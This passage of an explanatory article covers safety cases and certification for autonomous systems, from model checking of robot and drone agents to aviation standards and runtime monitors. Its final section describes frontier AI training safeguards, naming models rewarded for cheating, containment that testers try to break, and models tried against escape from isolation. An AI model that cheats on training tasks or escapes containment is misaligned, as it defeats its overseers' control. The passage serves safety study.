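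| The robot is across within 4 seconds of the reading | Timing tests, including with a full load and a weak battery | 2 |
| The robot's computer executes the checked program correctly | Version records, hardware data and an assessment of the tools | 2 |

The allowed failures add up to ten. This is cautious, because it treats every failure as a collision, and most would do no harm.

Tests could hardly establish the zero that the model check supports, but the other rows need measurements, which can take many trials. Suppose that once in every 100 crossings, the robot takes a reading while a forklift is within 12 metres. To stay within four failures per million crossings, the sensor can miss at most one in 2,500 of these forklifts. With or without the model check, the developers would need about 7,500 trials with a forklift nearby, and no misses, to be 95% confident of this.

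It does save work later, since a new sensor that sends the same percepts requires new trials but no new model check.

Human reviewers still have to judge whether ten collisions per million crossings are acceptable, whether the formula given to the checker matches the claim in the table, and whether the argument omits a hazard, as this one does by leaving out pedestrians.

### Formal proof in the rules for aviation software

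Aviation standards already provide for formal evidence. According to Fisher and colleagues, complying with the objectives of DO-178C is the primary way to get software approved for civil aircraft. A supplement, DO-333, adds to those objectives and changes or replaces some of them for developers who use formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes model checking. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends formal methods for software at all but the lowest of its safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable a safety function has to be.

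Proof is attractive in aviation because the safety targets are impractical to demonstrate by flight testing alone. Fisher and colleagues give a typical limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence through flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or over 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A proof can cover some of the software's behaviour without any flying, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for the aircraft.

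Anyone who assesses such a proof has to consider whether the tool has bugs and whether what it searched matches what will fly. AJPF checks the agent's own source code, but as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* notes, a Gwendolen agent runs as bytecode, a compiled form of the program, on a Java virtual machine. The developers therefore need separate evidence that the compiler and the virtual machine preserve the properties proved of the source code.

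### Standards written for less autonomous machines

Certifiers often assume that a machine faces a finite set of hazards, that developers can identify them all in advance, and that the set won't change during the machine's life. Fisher and colleagues doubt that this approach works for systems such as a care robot that learns in people's homes. A model checker's list of percepts has a similar limit.

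Another difficulty is that standards are written in ordinary language, while a checker needs formulas. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues called it hopeless to expect existing algorithms to turn whole standards into clean, complete specifications. Even when researchers checked an aircraft agent against just three Rules of the Air, people wrote the formulas.

Engineers can also derive a model of a system from logs of its operation and check that model against the rules, but the result covers only the kinds of behaviour in the logs. If the logs include no case of two people approaching a delivery robot at the same moment, the model may not show how the robot would respond. Program model checking covers this situation as long as the percept list includes it.

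Checking a BDI agent can also help certifiers who need to know why a system acted. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the limit with one that speeds deliberately to avoid an accident. A checker can prove that an agent never chooses a speed above what it believes the limit to be. Whether an agent should ever be allowed to speed deliberately is a legal question, and Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time didn't permit speeding even in life-threatening situations.

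They propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, called reactions, rules and principles, and considering certification separately for each:

- *Reactions* are the fast responses of the control system, such as keeping a car in its lane. Physical proofs and tests are the natural evidence for them.
- *Rules* govern ordinary decisions, such as stopping at a red light. A check of the agent's reasoning fits best here, because a rule of this kind translates easily into a property about beliefs and actions.
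- *Principles* apply in the rare cases where following a rule would be worse than breaking it, for example when a car briefly has to use the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. A checker can confirm that the agent follows a given ranking of principles, but people have to approve the ranking.

Verifiers should separately check when an agent switches from following rules to applying principles, because an agent that can set the rules aside in an emergency might also do so when there isn't one. For example, they could prove that an autonomous car never crosses to the wrong side of the road unless it believes that a crash is otherwise unavoidable.

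Standards that deal directly with autonomy are fairly new. The British standard BS 8611, from 2016, gives guidance on identifying and reducing the ethical risks of robots. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) mentions two projects then in progress at the engineering association IEEE, P7001 on transparency and P7009 on fail-safe design. Staff of the UK's nuclear regulator have co-written principles for robots in hazardous environments, which recommend that autonomous components be "as transparent and verifiable as possible".

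These descriptions show support for verification in general, but not a requirement to model check an agent's decisions. Most date from 2018 to 2021, so developers who seek approval today have to consult the current rules, including the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation, before assuming that such a check is required or unnecessary.

### When the conditions of approval change

Fisher and colleagues explain that certification fails if an assumption in the safety case stops being true, although the system isn't necessarily unsafe. At the crossing, buying a faster forklift would invalidate the certification. They propose monitoring such assumptions during operation, and they used monitors in an automated manufacturing competition to check a robot's speed and its distance from people. Some monitors have to predict problems. A drone's monitor, for example, has to estimate how much charge the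 rest of the flight will take, because if it reports a problem only when the battery is nearly empty, the drone can't get home.

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* gives this task to the agent itself. Fisher and colleagues have the system assess whether it is still within the bounds under which people certified it, rather than renew its own certificate. The system uses a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case, and a self model, which describes its components and how they should behave. For example, if a sensor that should send 20 updates a second sends only 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty, inform the operator and rely on other sensors.

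Their main example is a drone that must send its flight status to a ground station at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send(status)

The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive:

working ⇔ (send ∧ receive)

When the drone's health monitoring reports damage to the antenna, the agent adopts the belief ¬working. A monitor then infers that the drone can't send and reports a violation of the requirement.

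That conclusion doesn't follow, because an antenna that isn't working in this sense can't send or can't receive, and one of the two functions may be intact. Fisher and colleagues go on to consider a case in which the antenna has lost only the ability to receive. The drone can then still meet the requirement, so the alarm is false. A false alarm matters because the last resort in their example is an emergency landing. Separate entries for sending and receiving would solve the problem. The mistake shows that the self model needs as much scrutiny as the agent's program.

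Model checking could help test the whole arrangement before it enters service. Fisher and colleagues suggest an environment model in which any subsystem may fail at any time, so that a checker can search for failures the agent handles badly. After a repair or reconfiguration, the system could be verified again with the new component's specification. They present only a design, and expect to write the first monitors by hand because safety cases are long, informal documents.

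### Safety cases for training AI models

AI developers have recently adopted the term "safety case". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, developers train one of their most capable models by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and calls them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new complexity at each level of capability.

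Feakins and colleagues' definition concerns deploying a system in a given context. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The model changes throughout training, so the safety case has to cover a system that isn't finished when reviewers read the argument.

The recommended safeguards fall into three groups. Alignment training includes removing flaws in the training tasks that would reward a model for cheating. Containment keeps the model in an isolated environment, which testers repeatedly try to break out of. Monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour during the run. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the review process. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses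 in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

This internal review is demanding, but it isn't certification as Fisher and colleagues define it, because the people who decide work for the developer. Outside standards may follow. The commentator thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

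The measures that 卜 lists rely on tests, reviews and monitoring rather than formal proof, which is unsurprising, since nobody can yet model check the reasoning of a large language model. But some of the software around the model is a good candidate for a check. For example, the training run is supposed to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. A model checker could search every order in which alerts, acknowledgements and restarts can occur. It might find that when two alerts arrive together, acknowledging one also cancels the other. A passed check would support the claim that unanswered alerts pause the run. The claim that the monitor raises an alert whenever the model misbehaves would still need other evidence, as would claims about the forklift sensor at the crossing.

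OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. To test containment, teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their isolated environment. If they fail, that is useful evidence about attackers of similar ability, but the next model trained may be more capable than any of them.
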